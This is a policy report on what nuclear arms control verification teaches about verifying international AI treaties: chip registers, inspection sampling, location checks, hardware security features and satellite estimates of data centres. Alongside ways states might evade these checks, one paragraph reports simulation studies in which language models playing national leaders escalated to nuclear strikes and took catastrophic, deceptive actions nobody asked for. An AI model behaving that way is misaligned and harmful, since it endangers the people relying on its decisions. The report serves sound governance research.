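# Lessons from nuclear arms control verification for international AI treaties

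## What nuclear verification does and what an AI treaty would need to check

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement. States have checked one another's compliance with nuclear treaties for more than fifty years, using satellites, inspectors, seals, seismometers and extensive record-keeping. AI policy researchers study this history because governments may one day want a treaty on advanced AI, and few would hold back their own programmes without some way of knowing whether their rivals were doing the same. Such a treaty might limit the computing runs that produce new AI models, or require tests before a model goes into wide use. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to the nuclear experience for lessons about AI.

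### Early enough and likely enough

No verifier can prove that a large country is hiding nothing. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), describes the goal as "sufficient confidence" and calls complete confidence unachievable. Verifiers try to detect a significant violation with acceptable probability. Each state decides for itself what "significant" and "acceptable" mean, and then they negotiate. The answer depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. A state that hides 400 of its 4,000 warheads gains little, but in a world without nuclear weapons, one or two hidden warheads could matter a great deal.

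The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets numerical targets for its safeguards, the checks it makes on civilian nuclear industry to detect and deter the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes their official objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and deterrence through the risk of early detection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the agency's figures. A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. "Timely" means before the state could finish the weapon, so inspectors return every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. For the most sensitive material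 at declared sites, the agency aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent. Critics think the quantities are too high and the intervals out of date, since modern centrifuges enrich uranium much faster.

Verification deters cheating because a government that expects to be caught before its first bomb is ready has little reason to start building one. It also reassures states that never meant to cheat. The IAEA describes itself as an "objective international auditor" whose findings dispel distrust, and distrust can lead states to want the bomb.

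*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) applies the same standard to AI. It calls for warning signs that are "early", meaning before a state gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage, and "reliable", meaning that detection is very likely, but it quantifies neither term. There is not yet an agreed AI equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium, and without one a detection probability has no defined amount to apply to.

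### Three families of agreement

The largest category of nuclear verification concerns non-proliferation. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. They report their nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors check these reports by counting, weighing and sampling the material, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

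The agency works under two types of agreement. The standard one, the comprehensive safeguards agreement, applies to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. VCDNP (2024) reads its wording as giving the agency two duties, to ensure that safeguards cover all of this material and to verify that nobody diverts the material they cover. Inspectors had few tools for the first duty and kept mostly to declared sites until 1991, when the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme exposed the gap. The Additional Protocol, whose model text the IAEA's board approved in 1997, requires states to report more and lets inspectors visit places beyond declared facilities. It is a separate agreement that states can choose to join. By Baker's count in 2023, over half of the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states had done so.

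The second family consists of the arms limits between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The IAEA had no part in these. The two powers counted delivery vehicles (missiles, submarines, bombers) because these are large and hard to hide, and they accounted for warheads only indirectly, through counting rules. They verified the 1972 agreements by national technical means alone (each side's own satellites and other remote sensors), because the Soviets had refused inspections on the grounds that they were a cover for espionage. The INF Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, brought inspectors onto missile bases. START I (1991) and New START (2010) extended inspections to long-range weapons.

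These later treaties relied on a database that each side could spot-check. Each side declared where all its missiles and bombers were and reported any changes. The other side checked the entries using satellite pictures and a fixed quota of visits, between 10 and 28 a year according to Baker. The inspectors mostly counted and measured things. At three missile assembly plants, foreign monitors lived near the gates and examined anything leaving that was big enough to hold a banned missile, but they didn't go inside.

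Test bans are the third family, and verifying them requires hardly any access. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never entered into force, but its network of about 300 stations is running. The stations detect shock waves in the ground, the sea and the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. They detected all six of North Korea's known tests. An AI training run sends out no comparable signal, though a large data centre gives off heat and draws a lot of power.

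Baker judges that the strongest widely used system in each family has had no known major failure, whereas weaker predecessors missed secret programmes. This record is limited evidence that the strongest systems work, because very few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under them, and the record would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

### Auditing an industry, checking a rival

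*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that people writing about AI who draw on nuclear verification often switch freely between two different tasks. The first is done by the IAEA, an international agency that works inside many states to establish that their civilian nuclear industries really are civilian. The secrets at risk are mostly commercial, such as the layout of an enrichment process, and states accept considerable intrusion so that the agency can form a complete picture.

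The other job of nuclear verification is to let rivals check each other's weapons. Each side both inspects and is inspected, so neither asks for access that it would refuse to give. Mayhew and colleagues describe the resulting inspection protocols as a list of permitted acts, with everything else forbidden. Inspectors confirm declared numbers at declared bases, while intelligence services search for hidden weapons.

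Wasil and colleagues blur two kinds of inspection. As precedents for inspecting data centres, they cite both New START, with its 18 highly structured visits a year, and the tamper-evident seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear material, which they rate as the most significant precedent for inspecting hardware in detail. Their inspectors would, among other tasks, read the activity logs of chips and examine records of large training runs. This is closer to the work of the IAEA, which audits what a site has been doing for months, than to that of New START inspectors, who counted the warheads on a missile. States accepted IAEA audits for power reactors and fuel plants, but a treaty between the United States and China would probably need audits of that depth in facilities that both governments regard as strategic assets. There is little nuclear precedent for this combination. The closest cases date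 from the 1990s, when American monitors tracked Russian weapons uranium as it was converted into reactor fuel, and when the two countries and the IAEA designed instruments that could confirm weapons-grade material without revealing secret data. The uranium programme ran for years, but the joint project with the IAEA ended in 2002 after political momentum faded.

### Two studies and what they can show

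Baker's report is a historical case study, written mainly while Baker was a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team. It covers the methods, track records and negotiation of nuclear arms control verification, drawing on treaty texts, a safeguards textbook, IAEA documents and negotiators' accounts. The AI half is deliberately limited to rules on training models with very large numbers of specialised chips. Compliance would be checked through features built into those chips, such as a tamper-evident activity log.

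Baker identifies the objections states raised against nuclear verification that are likely to return with AI, chiefly secrecy and security, direct cost, and the lack of legal and political precedent. For each one, Baker asks whether a nuclear verification system faced a similar or greater difficulty but was still adopted and succeeded. Baker answers yes each time, provided that researchers first develop secure and affordable ways to check chips and states set up a modest early system they can build on.

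This method can show that a given obstacle did not prevent an earlier agreement, but not that states would overcome all the obstacles together, because the precedents come from different treaties. The superpowers disclosed their missile bases to each other under one set of agreements, and non-nuclear states paid for regular industrial audits under another. The conclusion also depends on engineering that did not exist in 2023.

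Wasil and colleagues start instead with a list of ten verification methods, which they compiled from the literature on AI and on other kinds of treaty and from informal interviews with experts. They say this process was not systematic. For each method, they give a description, a precedent and an example of how a state might evade it.

| Group | Methods | What it requires | Ways to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
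| National technical means | Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | No consent from the suspected state | Build underground; buy through shell companies |
| Access-dependent | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | Permission from the inspected state | Doctor the logs; hide hardware or code |
| Hardware-dependent | Chip location tracking, chip-based reporting | Rules that bind the makers of advanced chips | Spoof the location; alter the chip's firmware |

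Their first group is broader than the treaty term it is named after, since it includes whistleblowers and bank records. The list helps show which tools might detect what another misses. The study includes no trials or estimates of detection probability, so it can't be used to judge how often any of the tools would succeed. It also leaves the deployment of finished models to later work.

### Choosing the rule

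Verifiers must look for different things under different rules, and the proposals differ a good deal. The simplest is a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Wasil and colleagues put the largest systems of 2024 at roughly 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but runs at 40 per cent of that rate in practice. A run of 10²⁵ operations then takes 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 290,000 chip-days. That is 3,200 chips for three months, 800 chips for a year, or 100,000 chips for three days.

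A verifier who knows how many chips a state owns can calculate the most computing it could do in a given time. If the state has only a few hundred chips, that maximum may be enough to show that it stayed below the threshold. But a company with 100,000 chips could pass the threshold in any week of the year, so the verifier also has to find out how the company used them.

A cap on data centres' computing capacity, or on the networking between their chips, is easier to check than a licensing requirement for large training runs, because inspectors can see the equipment. The cap limits how fast anyone can train a model, but not what they train. To check compliance with a licensing requirement, the verifier must establish that every large run had permission and used the code and data in the application.

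A treaty could go further and set conditions on deployment. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a successor to the 2023 study, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rule that developers must test whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and must deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale release. An inspector would have to confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested. In their view, checking most such rules comes down to identifying the models, data and code that a developer used, so that somebody can run tests on them. They divide this task into checking the declared uses of large computing clusters and making sure that there are no undeclared ones, which is similar to how IAEA inspectors divide their work.

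They also warn that, for every rule on the list, verified compliance does not guarantee safety. For example, a model may be dangerous even if a verifier proves that its training used fewer than a set number of operations. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to reach the same capability, so Baker suggested in 2023 that a treaty would have to keep revising its limit.

### Chips in the place of uranium

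The IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium for two reasons. Obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest part of making a bomb, harder than designing or assembling it. The material is also unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive. Advanced chips are fairly hard to obtain too, since large-scale training needs thousands of them and only a few firms can make them. They are also physical objects that can carry serial numbers, which helps with tracking. Algorithms and data, the other ingredients of AI progress, are information, and Baker considers them harder to track.

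The analogy between tracking nuclear material and tracking chips weakens once the chips are installed. If plutonium is diverted, inspectors can detect the loss because the stock no longer matches the accounts. But a chip that has spent a month on a prohibited training run is still in its rack, with the right serial number. Inspectors can therefore find missing chips by counting, but they need some record of chip activity to detect misuse.

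Counting is even less useful for learning how a model behaves. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear checks rely on physical measurements that experts on either side can validate. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument measures a model's intentions or abilities in this way, and attempts to read them from a network's inner workings have not produced evidence that all experts would accept.

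### Baker's list, three years on

Baker compares nuclear technology and AI in an appendix. Both have civilian uses that share equipment with the dangerous ones, and both involve secrets that honest parties want to protect. A treaty on either would have to bind companies as well as governments, hold up against a determined state, and draw on verified accounts of physical items. It might have two parties or many.

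Uranium enrichment scatters telltale particles that inspectors can collect with a cloth, but AI leaves no obvious equivalent. Verifiers of an AI treaty may have to work out how someone used a computer, which no nuclear inspector has needed to do. The supply chain for high-end chips is more concentrated than the one for uranium, which helps AI verifiers. Nuclear negotiators had seen what the weapon does, while some AI risks were still speculative in 2023.

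Hatz argues that such differences do not undermine the comparison, because learning that a nuclear method would fail for AI is itself a lesson. That is fair for much of the literature. But Baker's main conclusion, that the obstacles could be reduced to a level states have managed before, requires the two cases to be similar in the relevant ways.

The last of these differences has shrunk the most. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 study escalated, in rare cases to nuclear strikes, and a 2025 study of twelve newer models found catastrophic actions and deception that nobody had asked for. According to Panda's essay, by September 2026 the debate included calls to "pace" the development of the most capable systems. Simulations still demonstrate the danger far less strongly than Hiroshima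 did, and Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the view that AI's risks match those of nuclear war is contested.

Checking how a computer was used still has no precedent, though the designs for doing so are now more detailed. Baker and colleagues describe six separate layers of evidence, including security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and interviews with staff. They concede that many of the technical parts have yet to be built or stress-tested. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that is not ready. This again raises the question of how much access a rival would allow.

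New START expired in February 2026 and, as Mayhew and colleagues note, nothing has replaced it, so the two largest nuclear powers no longer have a treaty limiting their arsenals. The verification procedures are still documented, but fewer and fewer people know how to negotiate and run them. Mayhew and colleagues fear that this skill will fade before anyone needs it again.

Baker left undecided whether the amount of equipment would make inspections too expensive, and whether inspectors could do their work without learning too many secrets. Both questions depend on what an inspector would have to do inside a data centre.

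## Counting AI chips and inspecting declared sites

Nuclear inspections begin with the state's own report. A state under a comprehensive safeguards agreement declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and certain waste sites. It describes the layout of each building and keeps accounts of the material in each area. Baker points out that these reports help even when the state lies, because a detailed lie is easier to disprove. A single visit can expose a false figure for one site, while exposing a false national total would require inspectors to know about many sites.

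### Counting, weighing and sealing

Inspectors compare the building with its floor plan, using tape measures, satellite pictures and sometimes equipment that can detect hidden rooms. Then they check the nuclear material. A state could take a lot from a few containers or a little from many, so inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers to detect large losses, and run more sensitive tests, including laboratory analysis, on a random sample to detect small ones. A full count at a large plant can take up to ten inspectors one or two weeks, and the plant usually has to shut down for it.

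Seals and cameras reduce the need to repeat that count. Each seal has a unique identifier that is hard to counterfeit. If the seals are intact and the recordings show that nobody touched a container, the last count still holds. Operators must also declare certain deliveries on arrival and hold them for a set time, during which inspectors may visit at short notice. When the figures don't match, the agency asks the state to explain and may measure everything again.

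Inspections of declared sites have a good but limited record. Baker found that in about fifty years of comprehensive safeguards agreements, up to 2023, no state had tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility covered by one. South Korea and Yugoslavia reportedly took tiny amounts. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to take a much larger amount of uranium from a safeguarded reactor, but it cancelled the plan when coalition bombing happened to destroy other equipment it needed. Inspections had not deterred that plan, and nobody knows whether they would have caught it in time. In North Korea, checks of the nuclear accounts during the first inspections did reveal that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

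Under perimeter portal monitoring, about 30 foreign monitors stayed outside a missile plant and watched its fence with sensors or cameras. Large objects had to leave through a designated gate, with advance notice, and the monitors measured, weighed or, if necessary, X-rayed them. New START dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

### A register for chips

Baker sketches how the same routine could apply to AI chips, to test whether known methods would be enough rather than to propose a policy. States would report every cutting-edge AI chip, including its location and unique identifier, and the machines that make such chips. They could keep data-centre chips only in factories, data centres, and storage or disposal sites, except when briefly moving them between these places.

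A state might under-report how many chips its factories make. To check, instruments on the production machines would count the output, purchase records for materials would give a second estimate, and monitors at the gates would look for undeclared shipments. Wasil and colleagues also propose a cruder check, which uses a factory's floor area and its number of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to estimate the most chips it could make. Inspectors could also take chips from the middle of the production line to see whether they contain the features that a treaty requires. Inspectors would have few factories to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines.

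Cameras and GPS devices would track the chips in transit. The data centre would have to keep each chip for a minimum time after it arrived, so that the operator could not keep claiming to have just shipped out whichever chip inspectors asked to see. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random from the register and ask to see those chips. They would also look for unregistered chips by counting the hardware in server rooms, searching other rooms, and guarding the exits so that staff could not move equipment before inspectors reached it. At the end of a chip's life, inspectors would watch it being destroyed, or the state would store it until it was obsolete.

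A state that reported working chips as broken could gradually assemble a large hidden cluster, unless somebody checked the discarded chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate, a world stock of 20 million chips would produce about 90,000 discarded chips a year.

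Baker counts at least five layers of defence against large numbers of chips being kept at undeclared locations, and three against tampering, and tentatively considers the scheme highly reliable. That judgement rests on the success of similar methods in nuclear arms control, since nobody has tried the scheme itself. Some of those methods were designed for bulkier objects such as missiles, which have to leave a factory by lorry or rail. Monitors at a chip factory would have far more to search, because a chip fits in a pocket.

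Wasil and colleagues propose that data-centre inspectors check identifiers and also confirm that the site's total computing power is below an agreed limit, that it uses only approved chip models, and that required security measures are in place. Inspectors could visit on a schedule, stay permanently, or come at short notice when a violation is suspected. The proposal also includes inspections of AI developers, in which inspectors would review code, check that the developer had carried out the promised safety tests, and interview staff. These inspections differ most from nuclear practice, because a developer can alter or hide software much faster than a plant can move uranium.

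### How many chips to examine

The IAEA designs its checks around a significant quantity of material, an interval between inspections and a detection probability. A chip treaty would need its own version of each, and Baker gives a formula that relates the three.

Suppose that a pool of N chips contains M chips involved in a violation. An inspector who picks one chip at random misses the violation with probability 1 − M/N, and one who makes n independent picks misses it with that probability multiplied by itself n times. To reach a detection probability p, and to repeat the check F times a year, inspectors must make this many examinations annually:

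F × log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide for N. If a violation takes 100,000 chips for a year, one round of about 464 examinations gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those chips. If better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed to 10,000, the round requires about 4,650 examinations. Raising the detection probability from 90 to 95 per cent requires only 30 per cent more examinations.

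The significant quantity therefore matters far more than the detection probability, and it depends on the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the chip speed assumed earlier, yearly checks with a detection probability of 90 per cent give these results:

| Limit on a training run (operations) | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Chips to examine each year |
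|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | about 580 |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | about 5,800 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | about 58,000 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | about 580,000 |

For comparison, Baker estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in their physical inventories and also check 25,000 seals. A limit of 10²⁵ would fit within that workload, but a limit of 10²⁴ would take about four times as many examinations.

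The interval between inspections should be shorter than the time a state needs to cheat. A state could use 600,000 chips for two months instead of 100,000 for a year, so inspectors would have to visit six times as often. But each round would need only about 76 examinations, because there would be more offending chips to find, and the yearly total would stay near 458. Inspectors could not visit often enough to catch very fast runs, since a cluster of 100,000 chips can perform 10²⁵ operations in three days. Detecting such a run would require continuous monitoring or a record that survives until the next visit.

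These small samples depend on assumptions that a cheat would try to break. The offending chips must be in the pool that inspectors draw from, which excludes any chip that was never registered. Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, so a register would start with gaps. Inspectors must also choose chips independently across the whole pool. Visiting five big sites and examining 90 chips at each would be cheaper, but it would miss a violation at a sixth site. A rival checking only one country would have a smaller pool. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million chips to China, and if 100,000 of those were in violation, 25 random examinations would be enough.

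Inspectors must also recognise a violation when they see one. If they spot only half of the offending chips they examine, they need about twice as many examinations, and if they can be fooled every time, no sample is large enough. In a case Avellar and Grunewald describe, American prosecutors in 2026 charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers replaced the missing servers with non-working dummies that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check in advance who will meet them, examine stickers for tampering and make sure the equipment runs. A stronger test is to have a powered-on chip prove its identity with a secret cryptographic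 key.

### What the visits would cost

Baker estimates the cost of detecting a violation that needs 10,000 chips for a year, which would require examining about 0.023 per cent of all chips annually. Baker assumes that each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day and, conservatively, that AI chips generate the entire world product. The interruptions would then cost 0.006 per cent of world product. The equivalent for IAEA inspections is 0.002 per cent, if nuclear power accounts for 0.4 per cent of world product and an average plant loses two days a year.

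Baker calls these calculations extremely rough. The two lost days are a guess, and the assumption about world product greatly inflates the figure for chips. But the estimate leaves out any interruption to chip factories, which Baker thinks could be much more expensive. It also depends on how many chips count as a violation. If 800 were enough, the same calculation would give 0.08 per cent, about forty times the IAEA figure. The number of visits looks more manageable. The IAEA made about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while Baker cites estimates of between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, not all of which hold advanced AI chips.

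Inspectors could also travel less. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the American export-control agency pick serial numbers at random and require the owners to send those chips to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had already left the country would probably arrive late or not at all. Nobody uses this method yet, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could identify fake chips.

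### Locating a chip from a distance

Wasil and colleagues judged in 2024 that their two hardware methods, location tracking and chip-based reporting, needed further research. Location tracking has since advanced. To locate a chip, a trusted server at a known place sends it a message, the chip signs its reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

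Researchers have built a basic location check for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported advanced chips.

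Locating a chip by timing its replies to servers works only when the chip is running and connected, so it would not detect a theft on the way to the data centre. A cheater could delay the replies to make the location less precise, or take over one of the servers. Scher and Thiergart consider the chip's secret key the main weakness, since anyone who extracts it can reply in the chip's place from anywhere.

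Under chip-based reporting, a chip or its networking equipment would send an alert when used in a prohibited way, for example when too many chips are connected together. The nearest precedent Wasil and colleagues found comes from video gaming, where Nvidia sold graphics cards whose firmware and drivers could detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. An owner who can replace the firmware can also disable the alert, and a government would have more reason to try than a miner.

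### What the chips computed

Apart from these alerts, most of the checks described so far establish only where chips are. Baker and colleagues list four claims that a verifier would have to check: developers describe their large computing jobs accurately; those jobs obey the rules; declared clusters do no large jobs in secret; and there are no secret clusters. Counting chips helps with the last claim. A cheat will break the rules in whichever way is hardest to detect, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check would catch it.

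Each of the six layers of evidence could in principle cover all four claims. Three layers rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies), and the other three rely on equipment.

One technical layer of verification uses security features inside the chip, such as secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved software. That software could then sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with related features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of them in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model without exposing confidential information. But these features have a poor security record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and chips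 used to verify a treaty would have to withstand attacks by governments.

Another layer records the traffic between chips without altering the chips themselves. Both sides would have to trust the recording device, and each would worry that the other had hidden something in it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses this with a design that needs no processor trusted by both sides. It fingerprints all the data that enters or leaves a cluster. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data, which changes if the data change but does not reveal them. The design is meant to show that declared jobs ran as described and that the cluster ran no others. Somebody would still have to check whether those jobs obeyed the rules.

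The remaining technical layer combines power meters and other sensors with spot checks. The developer declares its computing jobs, and the verifier reruns random pieces of them on a secure computer to see whether the results match. The sensors measure the chips' total work, and the declared jobs must account for nearly all of it. The margin of error could be a serious problem. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 1 per cent gap over a year equals a year's work by 1,000 chips, which is more than a run of 10²⁵ operations requires.

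*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys how close hardware governance tools are to use. It found that most of the feasible ones support monitoring or administrative enforcement. The tools that an international treaty most needs were still in research and development in April 2026. The table combines the survey's ranking with the other assessments.

| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now, given access | Counting chips, checking serial numbers, installing cameras |
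| Prototype or limited version | Location by reply delay, confidential testing of models, signed certificates of what a chip ran |
| Research and development | Counting operations inside the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, hardware off-switches |

### Chips already in use

Features built into new chips don't cover the millions already installed. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices outside the chip are attractive mainly because technicians could add them to existing equipment. Scher and Thiergart describe one such device, a secure processor attached to an AI chip that can save snapshots of its memory and control which other chips it connects to. A protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test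 one version in less than two years. The 2026 survey still listed this type of device as in research and development.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest the simpler measure of restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could keep its fast internal links but have only a slow connection to the outside. This connection would be fast enough to send text answers to users, but too slow for the group to contribute efficiently to a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. Inspectors would, however, need physical access to the equipment and continued monitoring to make sure that nobody reconnected it.

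Where no method gives enough assurance about what a chip is doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that its owner power it down and that inspectors keep checking that it stays off. Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying a training run, but the owner would lose the use of the hardware.

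## Finding undeclared sites: satellites, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Counting chips at declared sites cannot reveal a data centre that a state has not declared. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem, and it led to their worst failures. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements, and Baker recounts that IAEA safeguards were not enough to detect them.

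### The programmes that inspectors missed

Iraq's programme did the most to change the inspection rules. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad to check its declared uranium, while Iraqi scientists worked on enrichment in other buildings on the same campus. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and within months they uncovered a large enrichment programme that Western intelligence agencies had also largely missed.

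The other three programmes were also discovered outside routine inspections. An Iranian exile group revealed two secret sites in 2002. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge parts. Israel bombed a building in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA concluded only years later that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

Baker reports that experts explain this gap in two ways, usually with little evidence. One explanation is that the negotiators of the standard agreement expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants. The other is that the negotiators thought few states could build a complete fuel cycle alone.

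The Additional Protocol, created in response to Iraq, requires states that join it to also report places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, some research laboratories and other buildings on a nuclear site. This helps inspectors even when a state leaves something out, because failing to declare a workshop is strong evidence of a secret programme, while the workshop's existence alone would prove little.

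The protocol let the agency visit more places but didn't give it spies or spy satellites. Baker finds that the IAEA identifies suspect sites mainly through tips from national intelligence agencies, and considers these tips irreplaceable. No treaty obliges governments to provide them. The agency adds credibility, because states may suspect that a rival's intelligence is biased or forged.

Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret fuel-cycle plant while under the protocol. This may be because the protocol deters cheating, but it also means the system is almost untested. The agency can also be slow. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force were free of undeclared activity.

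### Iran since 2019

Iran has been the only serious test of the Additional Protocol. While Iran was applying it, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites and found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain. At least some of the tips about the sites had come from other states. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, and the IAEA's board did not formally find it in breach of its safeguards obligations until 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in later that month.

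Inspectors have not been back to the bombed sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that they inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the board's November meeting. According to a confidential IAEA report described in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Associated Press, 2026), the agency can no longer verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. That is about ten significant quantities, and inspectors should normally check it every month. The agency also cannot verify an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran first mentioned in June 2025. Inspectors were due there on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know the plant's exact location.

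Iran says monitoring cannot resume under the threat of attack. Its ambassador, quoted in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), argued that blaming Iran for the interruption reverses cause and effect. Whoever is right, the protocol's methods produced evidence while Iran applied the protocol, and inspectors could no longer see most of Iran's nuclear program once access ended.

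### Watching from outside

States can look for some violations without anyone's permission. Satellites and other national technical means were enough to verify the SALT agreements of 1972 because missile silos and submarines are large. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Later treaties required each side to display some missiles, sometimes by opening the roof of a shelter, and to make different types of weapons look different.

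The test-ban network has the clearest record. North Korea announced each of the six tests that the network detected, so analysts could check the results against known events. Analysts locate a test by comparing when the shock waves reach different stations, and they trace airborne particles to their source by modelling the winds backwards in time. The main doubtful case in test-ban history, a possible explosion in 1979, came before the network existed.

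Russia's banned missile took much longer to expose. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence. In 2014, 26 years after the treaty entered into force, the United States accused Russia of secretly developing and flight-testing the missile. Baker tentatively judges that American monitoring was adequate but calls the timing ambiguous. A government may know about a violation long before it accuses anyone, so outsiders cannot tell how long detection took.

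Verifiers of an AI treaty would have no explosions or test flights to watch for, so from a distance they would mostly look for buildings. Wasil and colleagues propose using commercial satellite images, which can show objects less than a metre across, and infrared images of waste heat. They also suggest a promise not to interfere with monitoring, like the one in START. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

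### Measuring Horinger from space

A recent estimate by Epoch AI gives an idea of how much outsiders can learn. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They bought high-resolution pictures of its three zones. The buildings were nearly identical, but those in the northern zone had few cooling towers, so they probably did not hold powerful AI chips. For the remaining four buildings, Cottier and Bye used the type, number and size of the cooling units to calculate how much heat the buildings could shed, and from that calculated that their computers could use 286 megawatts in total.

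Next they worked out which buildings were running. One picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in others the fans had coloured "ghosts", a sign that they were turning. Three of the four buildings appeared to be in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the computers in these buildings use 170 megawatts. That figure is reduced to account for empty racks, based on a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for the district.

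Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside, so the researchers inferred them from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips went into service four months after sale. They estimated about 113,000 Huawei chips, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. Their 90 per cent range is 36,000 to 141,000.

How much that uncertainty matters depends on the treaty. If a treaty limited training runs to 10²⁵ operations, Horinger could easily exceed the limit at either end of the range. At the chip speed assumed in this report's earlier examples, a run of that size would take the site about eight days at the low end and two days at the high end. But if a treaty capped each site at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, the estimate would be too imprecise to show whether Horinger complied.

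The cooling method has worked well where Epoch AI could check it. Two estimates almost exactly matched the known cooling capacity, and others fell between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference figure. But when the researchers mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, their model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

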